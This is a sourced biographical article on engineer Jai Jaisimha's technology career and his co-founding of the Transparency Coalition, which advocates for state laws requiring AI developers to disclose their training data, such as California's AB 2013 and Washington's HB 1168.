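# Jai Jaisimha: technology career and the founding of the Transparency Coalition

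## Education, research and technology jobs up to 2023

Jai Jaisimha is a Seattle engineer and entrepreneur who worked for about 25 years in digital media, mobile software and advertising technology before co-founding the nonprofit Transparency Coalition with Rob Eleveld in 2023. The Coalition advocates for rules on AI, mainly in US state legislatures, and its first demand is that developers disclose their training data.

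Most of Jaisimha's career came before generative AI, which is AI such as ChatGPT that produces new text, images, audio or video. He worked first on repairing faxed pages, then on music streaming, app-store marketing and software for personnel departments. Much of the public account of his career comes from his own biographies, but patents, a conference paper and trade coverage from the time confirm parts of it.

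### Degrees and doctoral research

Jaisimha earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and communications engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee, a master's in electrical engineering at Tulane University, and a Ph.D. in electrical engineering at the University of Washington in 1996, with Eve Riskin as his adviser. *Jai Jaisimha*, his affiliate professor biography from the University of Washington's Department of Electrical & Computer Engineering, lists all three degrees and gives his doctoral field as AI, computer vision and information retrieval. In *Gen AI Series*, an interview on the podcast From Startup to Exit, Jaisimha said he took his first AI class in the late 1980s and did research in the field in the early 1990s.

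Jaisimha's doctoral work used statistical pattern recognition, methods that learn from examples how to sort new cases. He applied them to datasets to make online browsing more interactive and personal, according to the university news article *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024). As a student he also interned at a start-up that did research for government agencies. Gillam writes that Jaisimha learned from the internship how much depends on choosing and cleaning the data, and on testing a model before anyone relies on it.

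*Model-based restoration of document images for OCR* (Jaisimha, Riskin and colleagues, 1996), a conference paper from the year of Jaisimha's doctorate, addresses the errors that optical character recognition (OCR) software makes on faxed pages. OCR software turns a picture of a page into text that a computer can search and edit. Faxing degrades the picture, so the software misreads letters that it would have read correctly on the original. One remedy is to filter the whole page, but this treats every part alike, even though the damage may be uneven and the software may have read most of the words correctly.

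The method in the paper has three stages. First, the researchers take calibration pages that they have both before and after faxing, cut out small images of words that the OCR software has probably misspelled, and overlay the clean and damaged images of each word. The pixels that differ are the defects. Second, they summarize these defects using vector quantization, which sorts patterns into groups and keeps one typical pattern for each group. Third, the program uses this summary to restore new faxed pages, filtering only the words that the software has very probably got wrong.

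On a sample of real faxed documents, the method removed up to 56.4% of the character errors that faxing had introduced. This figure excludes errors the software would have made on the clean page, and it is the best result from the various settings that Jaisimha and his co-authors tried.

Jaisimha told Gillam that he had built early versions of AI models similar to those now in use. The paper supports this only loosely. Its model learns from examples, and the calibration pages are training data in the full sense, because their quality limits how good the model's catalogue of fax damage can be. But the model is a small statistical summary built to repair images of words, very different from a system that generates text or images.

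The paper's first author is "Mysore Y. Jaisimha". It is a fairly safe inference that this is Jai Jaisimha, because Riskin is a co-author and the paper dates from the year of Jai Jaisimha's doctorate. The employers also match. Patent Leaderboard's *Mysore Y. Jaisimha*, a compiled list, has eight patents by a Seattle-area inventor of that name, including four from RealNetworks and three from Microsoft, and Jai Jaisimha worked for both companies.

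### RealNetworks and Microsoft

RealNetworks, a Seattle company, pioneered streaming media with the RealAudio player in 1995, according to the company profile *RealNetworks, Inc*. Jaisimha's biographies mention senior management roles there and at Microsoft but give no dates or exact titles. The patents help establish when he worked there and what he worked on.

The RealNetworks patent goes back to a 1998 application. *System and method for regulating the transmission of media data*, by Jaisimha and Barrett, starts from a complaint by companies that put music and video on the web. A listener could either stream a song, which left no copy on the computer, or download and keep it, and the provider had little control over which. Requiring a password would drive visitors away. The computer's operating system could block all access to a file but could not allow one kind of use and forbid another.

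They wrote the permission into the file itself. Whoever prepares the song picks an option from a menu, and the encoding program turns the choice into a number from 0 to 4. Zero allows streaming only, 1 also allows the listener to record the stream, and 2 allows a fast download. The numbers 3 and 4 allow streaming and downloading at once, with and without recording. The program pads the number with random bits, encrypts it and places it in the header, the descriptive data at the front of the file. When a listener clicks on a link, the player first fetches the header, decrypts the number and checks whether it allows what the listener wants to do. If it does not allow a download, the server streams the song instead. The scheme needs players that enforce the code, and in the version the patent describes, the player and server check each other's identity before transferring any file.

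The US patent office granted this patent in November 2002. Three more patents from the same line of work followed, the last in 2011. RealNetworks later assigned the original patent to Intel.

Jaisimha worked on a related problem at Microsoft. A patent application dated June 27, 2005 lists him among its five inventors, which places the job around that time. *Remotely controlling playback of content on a stored device* (Rosenbloom, Sadovsky and colleagues, 2009) describes a portable music player connected to another device, such as a car stereo. In one existing arrangement, the stereo copied a song from the player and played the copy. This failed with copy-protected music because only registered devices could receive the files, and the stereo was not registered. In the Microsoft design, the file stays on the player. The stereo sends commands, and the player plays the song and reports each change,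 such as a new song, back to the stereo. These reports keep the stereo's playback information current, which would not be possible if it could only send commands such as "skip" or "pause".

Not all the patents concern music. *Registering, transferring, and acting on event metadata*, by Rosenbloom, Sadovsky and Jaisimha, describes how a user registers information about an event at one site and carries it on a portable module to another, where a machine processes it.

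### Medio, AOL and Appnique

After Microsoft, Jaisimha moved further into mobile phones. He told Game Developer, a trade site, that he had already built applications for the first version of Symbian, an early phone operating system, around 1998. Gust's *Appnique*, an old company profile on a site for start-ups and investors, lists two later titles, vice president of engineering at Medio Systems and vice president of mobile platforms at AOL. *Jai Jaisimha*, a short biography from the same period, lists the same titles. But GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote in 2012 that he had been Medio's vice president of product. He may have held both posts at Medio. The sources don't date the Medio or AOL job, and it is unclear which came first, but both probably fall between the Microsoft application of 2005 and the founding of his own company in 2009.

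Medio was a mobile search start-up. By June 2011, it was developing mobile Internet software and predictive analytics and had four venture investors, according to the trade notice *Medio Systems Snags Engineering VP From VMware* (2011). UW ECE adds that Nokia bought Medio in 2014, but Jaisimha was running another company by 2012, so little about his own work can be inferred from the sale. The only available details of his AOL job are his title and a general statement that he led work there on distributing music and video online.

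Jaisimha's own company began as Open Mobile Solutions, a marketplace where businesses could find people to build mobile apps. He told GeekWire that the bigger problem turned out to be that even a good app could get lost among the hundreds of thousands in the stores. So the company turned to Appnique, a tool for getting apps noticed. Gust gives September 2009 as Appnique's founding date, while GeekWire described the product as newly unveiled in 2012. The business probably started in 2009 under its earlier name.

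In 2012 Appnique had eight people and had just raised $400,000, some of it from the Seattle investor Rudy Gadre. It was looking for up to $600,000 more. Customers paid between $50 and $1,000 a month, while a local rival, MobileDevHQ, charged $50 to $150 for its standard plans.

In 2012 the company tracked more than one million apps across the Apple and Google stores; according to the later Gust profile, it tracked more than two million a day. The tool identified each app's competitors and monitored them. It alerted the customer when a competitor changed its title or added keywords to its description, when the number of reviews jumped, or when an average rating changed. It also suggested search terms, with estimates of how many people used each one and how hard it would be to rank for it.

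In the Game Developer interview, Jaisimha advised the small developer of a game called "Across the Table - Hockey". He assumed that hardly anyone searches for "across the table", so he suggested checking whether the phrase had any value as a keyword, seeing which words similar games used, and trying the sport's common terms, since the dullest description often works best. He also recommended reading reviews by people who liked the game and testing their adjectives as keywords.

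The company's second line of business was advertising. According to Gust, it ran its daily app data through an "optimization engine" and used the results to target paid campaigns on Facebook, Google and other advertising networks. Neither Gust nor Game Developer explains how the company used data about apps to choose who would see an advertisement. One plausible explanation is that advertisers could target interests suggested by apps similar to the customer's and the words that drew people to them. According to UW ECE, the aim was to direct marketing money to the audiences most likely to buy.

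Jaisimha did explain one way the two lines supported each other. A person who clicks on an advertisement for an app lands on its store page, where the description and screenshots decide whether they download it. In a hypothetical case, if a better page raised downloads from 10 to 20 per 100 visitors, each download would cost the advertiser half as much. Appnique also had a free version, which covered one game and ten keywords. In exchange, its users told the company how many installs they had.

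### Hitch Works and Amazon

Jaisimha's next start-up was Hitch Works, which sold software to large employers. According to his own biographies, he was its chief technology officer. When the software company ServiceNow (2022) announced that it was buying Hitch, the only leaders it named were the founder, Kelley Steven-Waiss, and the chief executive, Heather Jerrehian. Press releases normally leave out other executives, so this isn't evidence against his claim, but the announcement doesn't establish when he worked there.

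Steven-Waiss had started Hitch inside HERE Technologies while in charge of innovation and personnel there, according to SEMI's *Kelley Steven-Waiss, Hitch Works*. Hitch's *Our Story* begins with a chief executive asking how much data science the company can do. In that account, the personnel system can count the employees with the title "data scientist" but can't find the accountant who learned to program or the analyst who would like to change jobs.

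Hitch's software kept a profile of each employee's skills, experience, career goals and location. It suggested matches between employees and short projects or full-time posts that needed their skills, so managers could staff projects from within the company and employees could find work that advanced their careers. Hitch compared this to a manufacturer's supply chain, with skills in place of parts. When demand for a skill exceeded what the staff could offer, the employer could see whom to train. In August 2021 Hitch (2021) announced another product, Hitch.Graph, which it billed as the industry's first "skills intelligence" technology.

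ServiceNow announced the purchase on June 3, 2022 and completed it on June 15. It planned to build Hitch's matching into its own platform, which large companies already used to handle requests to their IT and personnel departments. In *ServiceNow Acquires Hitch*, the industry analyst Josh Bersin called Hitch a small player in a massive market. He wrote that it had landed some big deals, but that every customer wanted to know how it compared with Workday, Oracle and many other vendors. ServiceNow saw Hitch as a way into software that employees use themselves. Bersin also thought that the usual approach, one central list of skills for a whole company, was failing because new jobs and technologies kept appearing, and that Hitch would let each department build the list it needed.

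Jaisimha's last employer before the nonprofit was Amazon. According to UW ECE, he left a "product leadership role" there in March 2023. Neither the product nor his starting date is public. If he stayed at Hitch until the sale, he worked at Amazon for nine months at most.

### How the biographies differ

Jaisimha's biographies agree on employers and degrees, but they describe the work differently depending on when they were written. The UW ECE biography must have been written after March 2023, because it mentions the departure from Amazon. It describes Jaisimha as advising start-up founders and does not mention the Transparency Coalition. The Coalition itself published the founders' page, *About us*.

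| Biography | Appnique | Jobs in digital media |
|---|---|---|
| Gust, Appnique years | App-store search and targeted campaigns on Facebook and Google | Employers and titles only |
| *Jai Jaisimha*, Appnique years | Reaching consumers on mobile devices more efficiently | AOL title only |
| UW ECE, after March 2023 | Advertising technology using AI, language processing and large language models | Pioneering work in distributing music and video |
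| Transparency Coalition, after its founding | "Privacy preserving" advertising technology using AI and large language models | Pioneering work that also respected users' privacy and protected creators and copyright holders |

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The label fits Appnique badly, at least for its early years. Nobody was selling such models in 2012, and neither Gust nor GeekWire mentions AI. Appnique's software, which weighs search words and app descriptions, can fairly be called natural language processing, the older and wider field of getting computers to handle human language. Jaisimha used that more modest term on the podcast, describing three ventures built on language processing and "what you might call AI". He also joked to the hosts that over the past 15 or 20 years he had probably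 pitched them several things as AI and meant something very different by it. The label is more plausible for Hitch. SEMI and ServiceNow mention only AI and machine learning, but language models were in commercial use by 2021 and are well suited to matching written skill profiles to written project descriptions.

There is little evidence for the "privacy preserving" label. Appnique itself tracked apps (their titles, ratings, keywords and installs), and nothing in the coverage suggests that it followed individual people around the web. But it also sold closely targeted campaigns on Facebook, which relied on Facebook's data about its users. Neither the Gust profile nor the GeekWire article presents privacy as a feature of the product, though one would expect them to if it had been a selling point. The patents don't particularly support the claim that the media work respected users' privacy either.

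The copyright claim is much better supported. The RealNetworks patent describes a system that lets a song's owner decide whether listeners may keep it, and the patent office classifies it under digital rights management, the technical protection of copyrighted material. The Microsoft patent partly describes a way to play protected songs through other equipment without breaking that protection. Eleveld also mentioned Jaisimha's early years in music streaming and digital rights management on the podcast but, as a co-founder, is not an independent source. The patents show that Jaisimha helped to invent such systems in 1998 and 2005, well before he had a nonprofit to promote. They do not show that he led the companies' efforts, and no comparable evidence has turned up for AOL. The systems also guarded against a different kind of copying, by listeners at home who wanted to keep a song.

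## Founding the Transparency Coalition with Rob Eleveld

### From a campfire to a nonprofit

When Jaisimha left Amazon in March 2023, he had known Rob Eleveld socially for about 15 years. Eleveld was about to leave Mastercard, which had bought Ekata, the company he ran. He had agreed to stay for two years after the sale, and that period ended in the summer of 2023.

Eleveld studied engineering and spent five years as a Navy submarine officer before going into business. He then ran four small or medium-sized technology companies. He told From Startup to Exit that he had closed two of them, each time laying off twenty-odd employees in person. Another of the four, Ekata, did much better. It grew out of the directory company Whitepages and sold identity checks and fraud detection to online businesses. Mastercard (2021) announced in April 2021 that it was buying Ekata for $850 million. The deal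 closed on June 9, according to Katten (2021), a law firm that represented some of the sellers.

By about June 2023, Eleveld was worried about how companies were releasing generative AI. He raised it with Jaisimha around a campfire on an annual camping trip, which GeekWire places on Whidbey Island, north of Seattle. A week later Jaisimha emailed to suggest they talk more about it. Only the founders can confirm the conversation and the email, but they told much the same story on two podcasts.

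Jaisimha became an affiliate professor at the University of Washington in September 2023. Gillam dates the Coalition's founding to October, as did Eleveld on the podcast. The group's first tax return, which Siviq's *Transparency Coalition Action Fund* reproduces from government data, lists September, and its accounting period starts on September 14. The founders probably registered the organization in September and began working in public a month later.

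Eleveld and his wife provided the first funding. He also knew from Ekata what it costs to buy data legally. The company spent $11 million on data licenses in a year when its revenue was about $67 million, more than on anything else except staff. Jaisimha understood the technical side of how developers build models. By June 2024 the two had briefed about 25 congressional staffers, and Eleveld gave much of the credit to relationships Jaisimha had built.

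### Why Jaisimha turned to policy

Jaisimha told GeekWire that he had always liked AI when it was applied to constrained problems with carefully chosen data. He had become concerned about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices" and about inflated promises of what the software could do.

Jaisimha and Eleveld started from harms that people were already reporting, such as deepfakes and hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. While other groups were trying to regulate what AI systems produce, they concluded that many of the problems, though not all, begin with the training data. A system can imitate someone's face or voice only because it has learned from pictures and recordings of people.

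So they asked that developers be required to name the sources of their data and say whether the material was in the public domain, licensed, the company's own, or used with the owner's permission. People could then check whether the data included their work or personal information and ask the company to remove it. Eleveld compared this disclosure to the nutrition label on a cereal box. He argued that it would not expose trade secrets, because these lie mostly in how a company processes its data, and because the large developers had already announced some of their licensing deals.

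Jaisimha's main complaint was that developers treated anything publicly available as theirs to use. Personal information becomes "publicly available" even when a stranger posts it on a website without permission. He also said companies were quietly rewriting their privacy policies so they could train AI on data people had given them for other purposes.

He connects all this to his own working habits. He told Gillam that building a company is "not just about making a cool demo" and also requires collecting data, cleaning it, testing the results rigorously and monitoring the system's performance automatically. He said he learned this at the University of Washington, and his research on faxes did follow the first three steps. He thought commercial developers were neglecting the early steps because each feared coming second. He added that companies had shrunk or closed their ethics teams when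 the teams got in the way of profit.

Jaisimha also makes the stronger claim that models trained on curated data hallucinate less. Gillam repeats it without citing any measurements. Eleveld's evidence was that Ekata's fraud scores went wrong in Europe and Southeast Asia because it had less good data there, but Ekata's software scored transactions rather than writing text. Research on language models supports only part of the claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model would make false statements even if its training text contained no errors. A fact that appears only once, such as an obscure person's birthday, gives the model no pattern to learn from. They also blamed tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, but the argument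 doesn't depend on who makes it. Cleaning the data should remove mistakes that a model would otherwise copy, but many of those it invents would remain. Disclosure alone doesn't clean the data, since a developer can publish an accurate list of bad sources.

The podcast's co-host Shirish Nadkarni asked whether it was too late, now that companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training their models. Jaisimha replied that developers train every improved model from scratch, so they can choose the data again each time. This is too sweeping, because developers also improve existing models with further training. But they still train new models from scratch, and a disclosure rule could apply to those.

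Eleveld's motives were broader. According to Knapp's *National coalition supports regulating AI to protect the public*, the notes to another podcast, he co-founded the group because he regarded social media as a failed experiment in leaving an industry unregulated. He had also spent years in payments, a heavily regulated industry, and thought technology affected people's lives more than finance did, with far fewer rules.

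Both founders expected disclosure to change what companies build. Eleveld argued that if developers had to pay for training data, they would make smaller models for particular jobs, such as detecting pancreatic cancer, instead of systems meant to answer every question. His forecast depends on licensing costs, which a law that only requires disclosure does not impose, though such a law may help copyright owners demand payment.

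### States before Congress

The founders chose to work in state legislatures first. Eleveld said that states move faster than Congress and copy one another, so a law that passes in one can turn up in several others at the next session. He gave California's car mileage standards and consumer privacy law as examples. By his count in June 2024, 17 states had some kind of privacy act. The founders began with Washington and California, which have many large technology companies, so their laws have a wider effect. They planned to reach eight or nine states in 2025, both Republican and Democratic.

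Jaisimha had noticed that Washington's legislative session lasted two and a half months and that most legislators there had one staffer. California's session was longer, its legislators had several experienced aides, and many had some background in technology. Eleveld thought that about 40 of the 50 state legislatures were more like Washington's. He described plenty of demand for AI rules from parents, copyright holders, unions and researchers, but very little supply, because legislators had no time to study the subject. The Coalition would explain the technology to them in person and offer wording for bills.

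Nadkarni objected that differing state laws are a pain for start-ups, which must track and comply with each one, and asked why not go to Congress. Eleveld answered that Congress was too dysfunctional to rely on, and that state laws would put pressure on it. Once eight or ten states have their own rules, he said, even the industry would prefer a single federal standard. He thought the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan bill, was getting a push for this reason.

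That bill expired when that Congress ended, so the example is weaker than it looked in June 2024. Nadkarni's worry has held up better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026 and describes the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. Jaisimha named the forum as an organization the Coalition works with, so it is not an opponent. Eleveld also did not mention that a federal standard could be weaker than the state laws it replaced. A start-up would still have fewer rules to follow, but the Coalition could lose what it had won in the states.

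The strategy spread beyond the first two states. Digital Democracy's *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)*, a page in a database of legislative records, lists testimony in Hawaii in April 2026. But legislators who are short of staff can take wording from anyone, so the gap that Eleveld saw in 2023 was open to technology companies as well. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that these companies are now trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

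### Two legal bodies and their money

The founders first set up a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Jaisimha thought being a nonprofit helped. He said that engineers who approach legislators are usually selling something, and that the group got meetings more easily than he had expected because it took no corporate money.

In April 2024 they added a 501(c)(3), which can offer donors a tax deduction. It took over research and public education and now uses the Transparency Coalition name. The older organization, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, kept the lobbying. The Fund's returns show a name change, so it is almost certainly the organization that GeekWire described as the Transparency Coalition.

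The tax returns on Siviq give the following figures for the two bodies:

| | Action Fund, Sept. 14 to Dec. 31, 2023 | Action Fund, 2024 | Coalition, Apr. 3 to Dec. 31, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $250,000 | $200,000 | $435,000 |
| Spending | $120,820 | $259,902 | $268,310 |
| Net assets at year's end | $129,348 | $69,757 | $190,912 |
| Pay to Jaisimha | $30,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Pay to Eleveld | $0 | $0 | $0 |

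The two organizations are small. Together they spent about $504,000 in 2024, not counting $24,000 that the Fund paid the Coalition for shared expenses. The Fund's largest cost was contractors and consultants. The Coalition posted teaching material about AI on its website and published its first research report, on privacy. It also paid about $60,600 to three fundraising consultants, but on its tax return it reported no receipts from their work that year.

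Jaisimha was paid $120,000 in 2024. Two-thirds of it came from the Coalition, where he was secretary, although the returns list 10 hours of work a week there and 30 at the Fund, which he chaired. They include no explanation for the difference. The hours may be rough guesses, since Siviq lists one hour a week for each founder in late 2023, when they were setting up the organization.

The public versions of the group's tax returns omit donors' names, so outsiders cannot check its statement that it takes no corporate money. The Elevelds provided the seed funding, so they probably gave much of the $250,000 in 2023, but neither founder has disclosed the amount.

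The Coalition's return does contain a clue about its own donors. To qualify as a public charity, the Coalition has to show broad support. A private donor's gifts count toward this only up to 2% of the charity's total income, which was about $9,184 in 2024. The Coalition had to exclude just $816, exactly the amount by which a single $10,000 gift would exceed the limit. The other $425,000 or so must have come in gifts below the limit or from other public charities, which the limit generally doesn't cover. Raising it all from gifts below the limit would have taken more than 45 donors. Much of the money may instead have come through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people recommend grants without appearing as the donor. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists one later funder, the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy, which gave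 $32,500 in 2025.

In May 2025 the Transparency Coalition (2025) announced four new board members. Three joined Eleveld on the board of the 501(c)(3): Christy Johnson of the consulting firm Artemis Connection, Leigh McMillan of Whitepages and Yoko Miyashita of the cannabis website Leafly. McMillan runs Whitepages, which Eleveld once led. Miyashita had been general counsel of Getty Images, which licenses photographs and so gains if AI developers have to pay for pictures. The fourth, Casey Mock, joined Eleveld and Jaisimha on the Action Fund's board. Mock had worked on tax policy at Amazon and then led policy at the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that Eleveld had already named as an ally. Jaisimha had been a director of both organizations in 2024, but the announcement lists him only on the Action Fund's board, and the Transparency Coalition's *Board of directors* page doesn't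 list him.

### Links with the University of Washington

Jaisimha is an affiliate professor in electrical and computer engineering, the department where he earned his doctorate. Universities usually give this title to people whose main job is elsewhere. The position gave him a way to meet researchers in other departments, including computer science, linguistics and law. He told Gillam that he wanted to bring their thinking to legislators and the public.

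His closest link is with Chirag Shah, a professor in the Information School who runs a research group called Responsibility in AI Systems and Experiences (RAISE). The group studies how to develop AI ethically, and Jaisimha connects it with Washington legislators through the Coalition. This gives lawmakers access to academic research and gives the Coalition some academic standing, but it doesn't mean the university endorses the Coalition's bills.

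Jaisimha also said he sometimes collaborates with the linguist Emily Bender, whose phrase "stochastic parrots" describes language models as systems that repeat patterns without understanding them. He uses the same image in *‘We’re starting to see other states act’ on AI*, the Transparency Coalition's summary of an interview with a center-right Washington podcast, calling an AI model "an excellent parrot" with no morality.

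The rest of his university work involves start-ups more than policy. He advises student teams on engineering projects and mentors students and faculty at CoMotion, the university's center for turning research into businesses. He also helps with its Innovation Gap Fund, which supports inventions on their way to commercial investment. Some of the start-ups he met at CoMotion came from the university's Institute for Protein Design and were training AI on data they had generated themselves, because nobody can collect protein designs by crawling the web. When the podcast's other host, Gowri Shankar, asked how the Coalition would avoid holding back AI that might cure cancer, Jaisimha pointed to these companies and said that a model for protein chemistry doesn't also need to summarize Shakespeare.

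## Jaisimha's role at the Coalition and testimony on state bills

### Title and duties

The Transparency Coalition called Jaisimha its co-founder and chief operating officer on June 17, 2025, in *TCAI’s Jai Jaisimha testifies at California AI Abuse Act hearing in Sacramento*. This is his most recent specific title on record. In written testimony for a Maryland hearing in March 2026, he used only "co-founder". He was also a director of the Action Fund as of May 2025.

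The public part of Jaisimha's job is explaining AI to state legislators. He testifies at committee hearings, helps legislators word their bills, and comments on bills in the press. Legislative witness lists give his affiliation as "Transparency Coalition.ai" and don't show which of the group's two legal entities he spoke for. He shares the work with Eleveld and with Steve Wimmer, who has also testified for the Coalition. The group usually credits its drafting and private meetings to both founders or to the whole organization, so his testimony is the work outsiders can most safely attribute to him.

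### California's training-data law, AB 2013

AB 2013, a bill by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, required AI developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The version that came before the California Senate Judiciary Committee on June 25, 2024 listed twelve items to disclose, according to the committee's official analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Developers would have to name the sources or owners of their datasets and give the number of data points, at least as a range. They would also have to state whether they had bought or licensed the data, whether it included personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they had used synthetic data (artificial data made to resemble real examples).

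Eleveld spoke for the bill first, in the Assembly's privacy committee, which approved it 8–1. The Transparency Coalition reported that he told members the requirements were not heavy-handed.

Jaisimha told the Senate committee that citizens know more about what goes into a pack of gum than about their AI models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*. He called the objection that training data is a trade secret "a false narrative". He argued that developers build generative models largely from the same data, and that the models differ because of the ingenuity that goes into training them. The bill did not require developers to disclose those training methods. Like Eleveld, he pointed to the licensing deals that the industry announces. The committee approved the bill 10–1.

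One weakness of this argument is that the version before the committee also required developers to describe how and why they had cleaned or processed their data, which is where Eleveld thought most of the trade secrets lay. The point about licensing deals is partly fair, but a company that announces a deal with one publisher reveals only that source, not how much of the training data came from it.

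Eleven business groups opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and associations of banks and insurers. A coalition that included TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems. The coalition complained that the definition of AI was broad enough to include simple statistical prediction, and that "training" included testing and fine-tuning. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, argued that disclosure could expose business strategies and that the words "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what else they had to publish.

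The June version of the bill applied to AI in general, but the final law applies only to generative AI. This change gave opponents part of what they wanted, because it excludes most of the simple prediction software that TechNet was worried about. The Senate then passed the bill 38–0 and the Assembly 75–0, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024.

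The Coalition says both founders worked closely with Irwin and suggested ways to strengthen and clarify the bill. The committee's analysis supports a more modest role. It lists the Coalition as one of nine supporters and describes the bill as "author-sponsored", which in Sacramento means that no outside group formally sponsored it.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued three days earlier, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to *xAI v. Bonta* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

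xAI's case is a direct challenge to what Jaisimha told the senators. If every developer used the same data, a summary would give competitors very little. But two companies can copy the same websites and keep different parts, and the selection may be worth hiding even when each page is public. Companies may also have a less respectable reason for secrecy. Supporters of the later Washington bill argued that the trade-secret objection comes from fear of liability, since a published list could help copyright owners sue.

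In March 2026, US District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The preliminary ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, supported the law in a brief filed on July 22, arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

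Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other leading developers were working to comply with the law, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports it. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

### Washington's HB 1168 and HB 2503

Representative Clyde Shavers modeled Washington's HB 1168 closely on the California law, with input from the Coalition. A developer that broke the rules would owe $5,000 a day, but the attorney general would first have to give it 45 days to fix any problem that could be fixed.

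At the first hearing, on January 17, 2025, Jaisimha relied mainly on California's example. He said that legislators there had already debated and negotiated the same requirements, and that companies all over the world were preparing to meet them. He added that Washington residents would get the same protections Californians would have from 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025) quotes this testimony.

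He also argued that the bill would add little paperwork because companies already keep the records. He told a reporter that anyone who scrapes data, or copies it automatically from websites, has to track what they have scraped, and that "any data engineer worth their salt" would confirm keeping a record. Richmond's *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property* identifies him only by his University of Washington post, although he was also the bill's main outside advocate.

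The California committee's analysis contains evidence against him on this point. It quotes an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, which cites a finding that many companies don't document the contents of their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal or copyrighted material. His claim and this finding can both be true, because a log of web addresses shows where the data came from, which covers the bill's first item, but not whether the pages contained personal information, which the bill also asked for. Checking billions of pages for personal information takes substantial work.

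Most of the opposition came from business associations. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025) lists witnesses from the Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association, TechNet and the Washington Retail Association. They wanted legislators to wait for recommendations from the state's AI Task Force, and said they had not had enough time to study the draft. They also pointed out that California's full-time legislature could fix its law year-round, while Washington's could not. Representative Stephanie Barnard, a Republican, suggested letting California go first and watching the results. Another Republican, Joshua Penner, proposed an exemption for trade secrets. The committee rejected it after Democrat Shelley Kloba said it would let companies hide anything by calling it a trade secret.

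Chamber of Progress had opposed AB 2013, but in Washington its representative, Robert Singleton, was the only witness listed as neither for nor against the bill. The report's summary of the neutral testimony compares training data to the nutrition label on food, "not a recipe". Eleveld uses nearly the same comparison to defend disclosure. Chamber of Progress still wanted clearer language and protection from spurious lawsuits.

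The committee approved an amended bill on January 28 by 8 votes to 5. The amendments removed the duty to state whether a dataset included copyrighted, trademarked or patented material. This was a substantial loss, because Shavers had presented the bill as a way for people to act when companies used their intellectual property without permission. Developers would still have had to name their sources, but copyright owners would have had to work out for themselves whether the datasets included their material.

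Jaisimha testified again on February 25, before the House Appropriations Committee, which had to approve the bill because enforcing it would cost the state money. The attorney general's office estimated the cost at $1.6 million for 2025–2027, falling to $500,000 by 2029–2031. The $1.6 million was roughly 0.002% of the state's two-year budget of about $70 billion. But Washington expected a shortfall of $10 billion to $15 billion, and the committee did not vote on the bill by the February 28 deadline.

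Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid* (2025) blames the failure of HB 1168 on the budget shortfall and on lobbying, including by Microsoft and Amazon. It adds that a few key Democrats on the committee backed away from the bill. The budget explanation is supported by public figures and by a deadline that stopped many other bills too. The hearing record confirms that the industry openly opposed the bill, but the claim about what changed the Democrats' minds comes only from the losing side. The Washington Policy Center's *The legislature showed surprising restraint on AI regulations* gives the critics' view that the bill was too vague and could have hurt Washington companies.

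The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (December 2025) recommended requiring developers to publish the provenance, quality, quantity and diversity of their training data. After its release, opponents could no longer ask legislators to wait for the task force's advice.

Shavers tried again in January 2026 with HB 2503. Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, supported the bill in *HB 2503 (AI Training data)*, partly because a violation would fall under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets both individuals and the attorney general sue. He thought individuals' right to sue mattered because the attorney general's office was short of money. The House technology committee approved the bill on January 28, but its last recorded action is a referral to Appropriations two days later, according to FastDemocracy's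 *HB 2503* (2026). It did not pass, and was the second training-data bill in a row to stop at Appropriations.

### Copyright, digital imitation and content labels

California's AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI. Knowing that a dataset contains copyrighted material doesn't tell a novelist whether it contains a particular novel. Jaisimha testified for the bill as an expert witness at its first hearing, on March 18, 2025, alongside Joely Fisher, an actress and the secretary-treasurer of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento* (2025). Fisher spoke for people whose work developers might use, and Jaisimha provided engineering expertise. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*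 (2025), shows that Bauer-Kahan chaired the hearing on her own bill.

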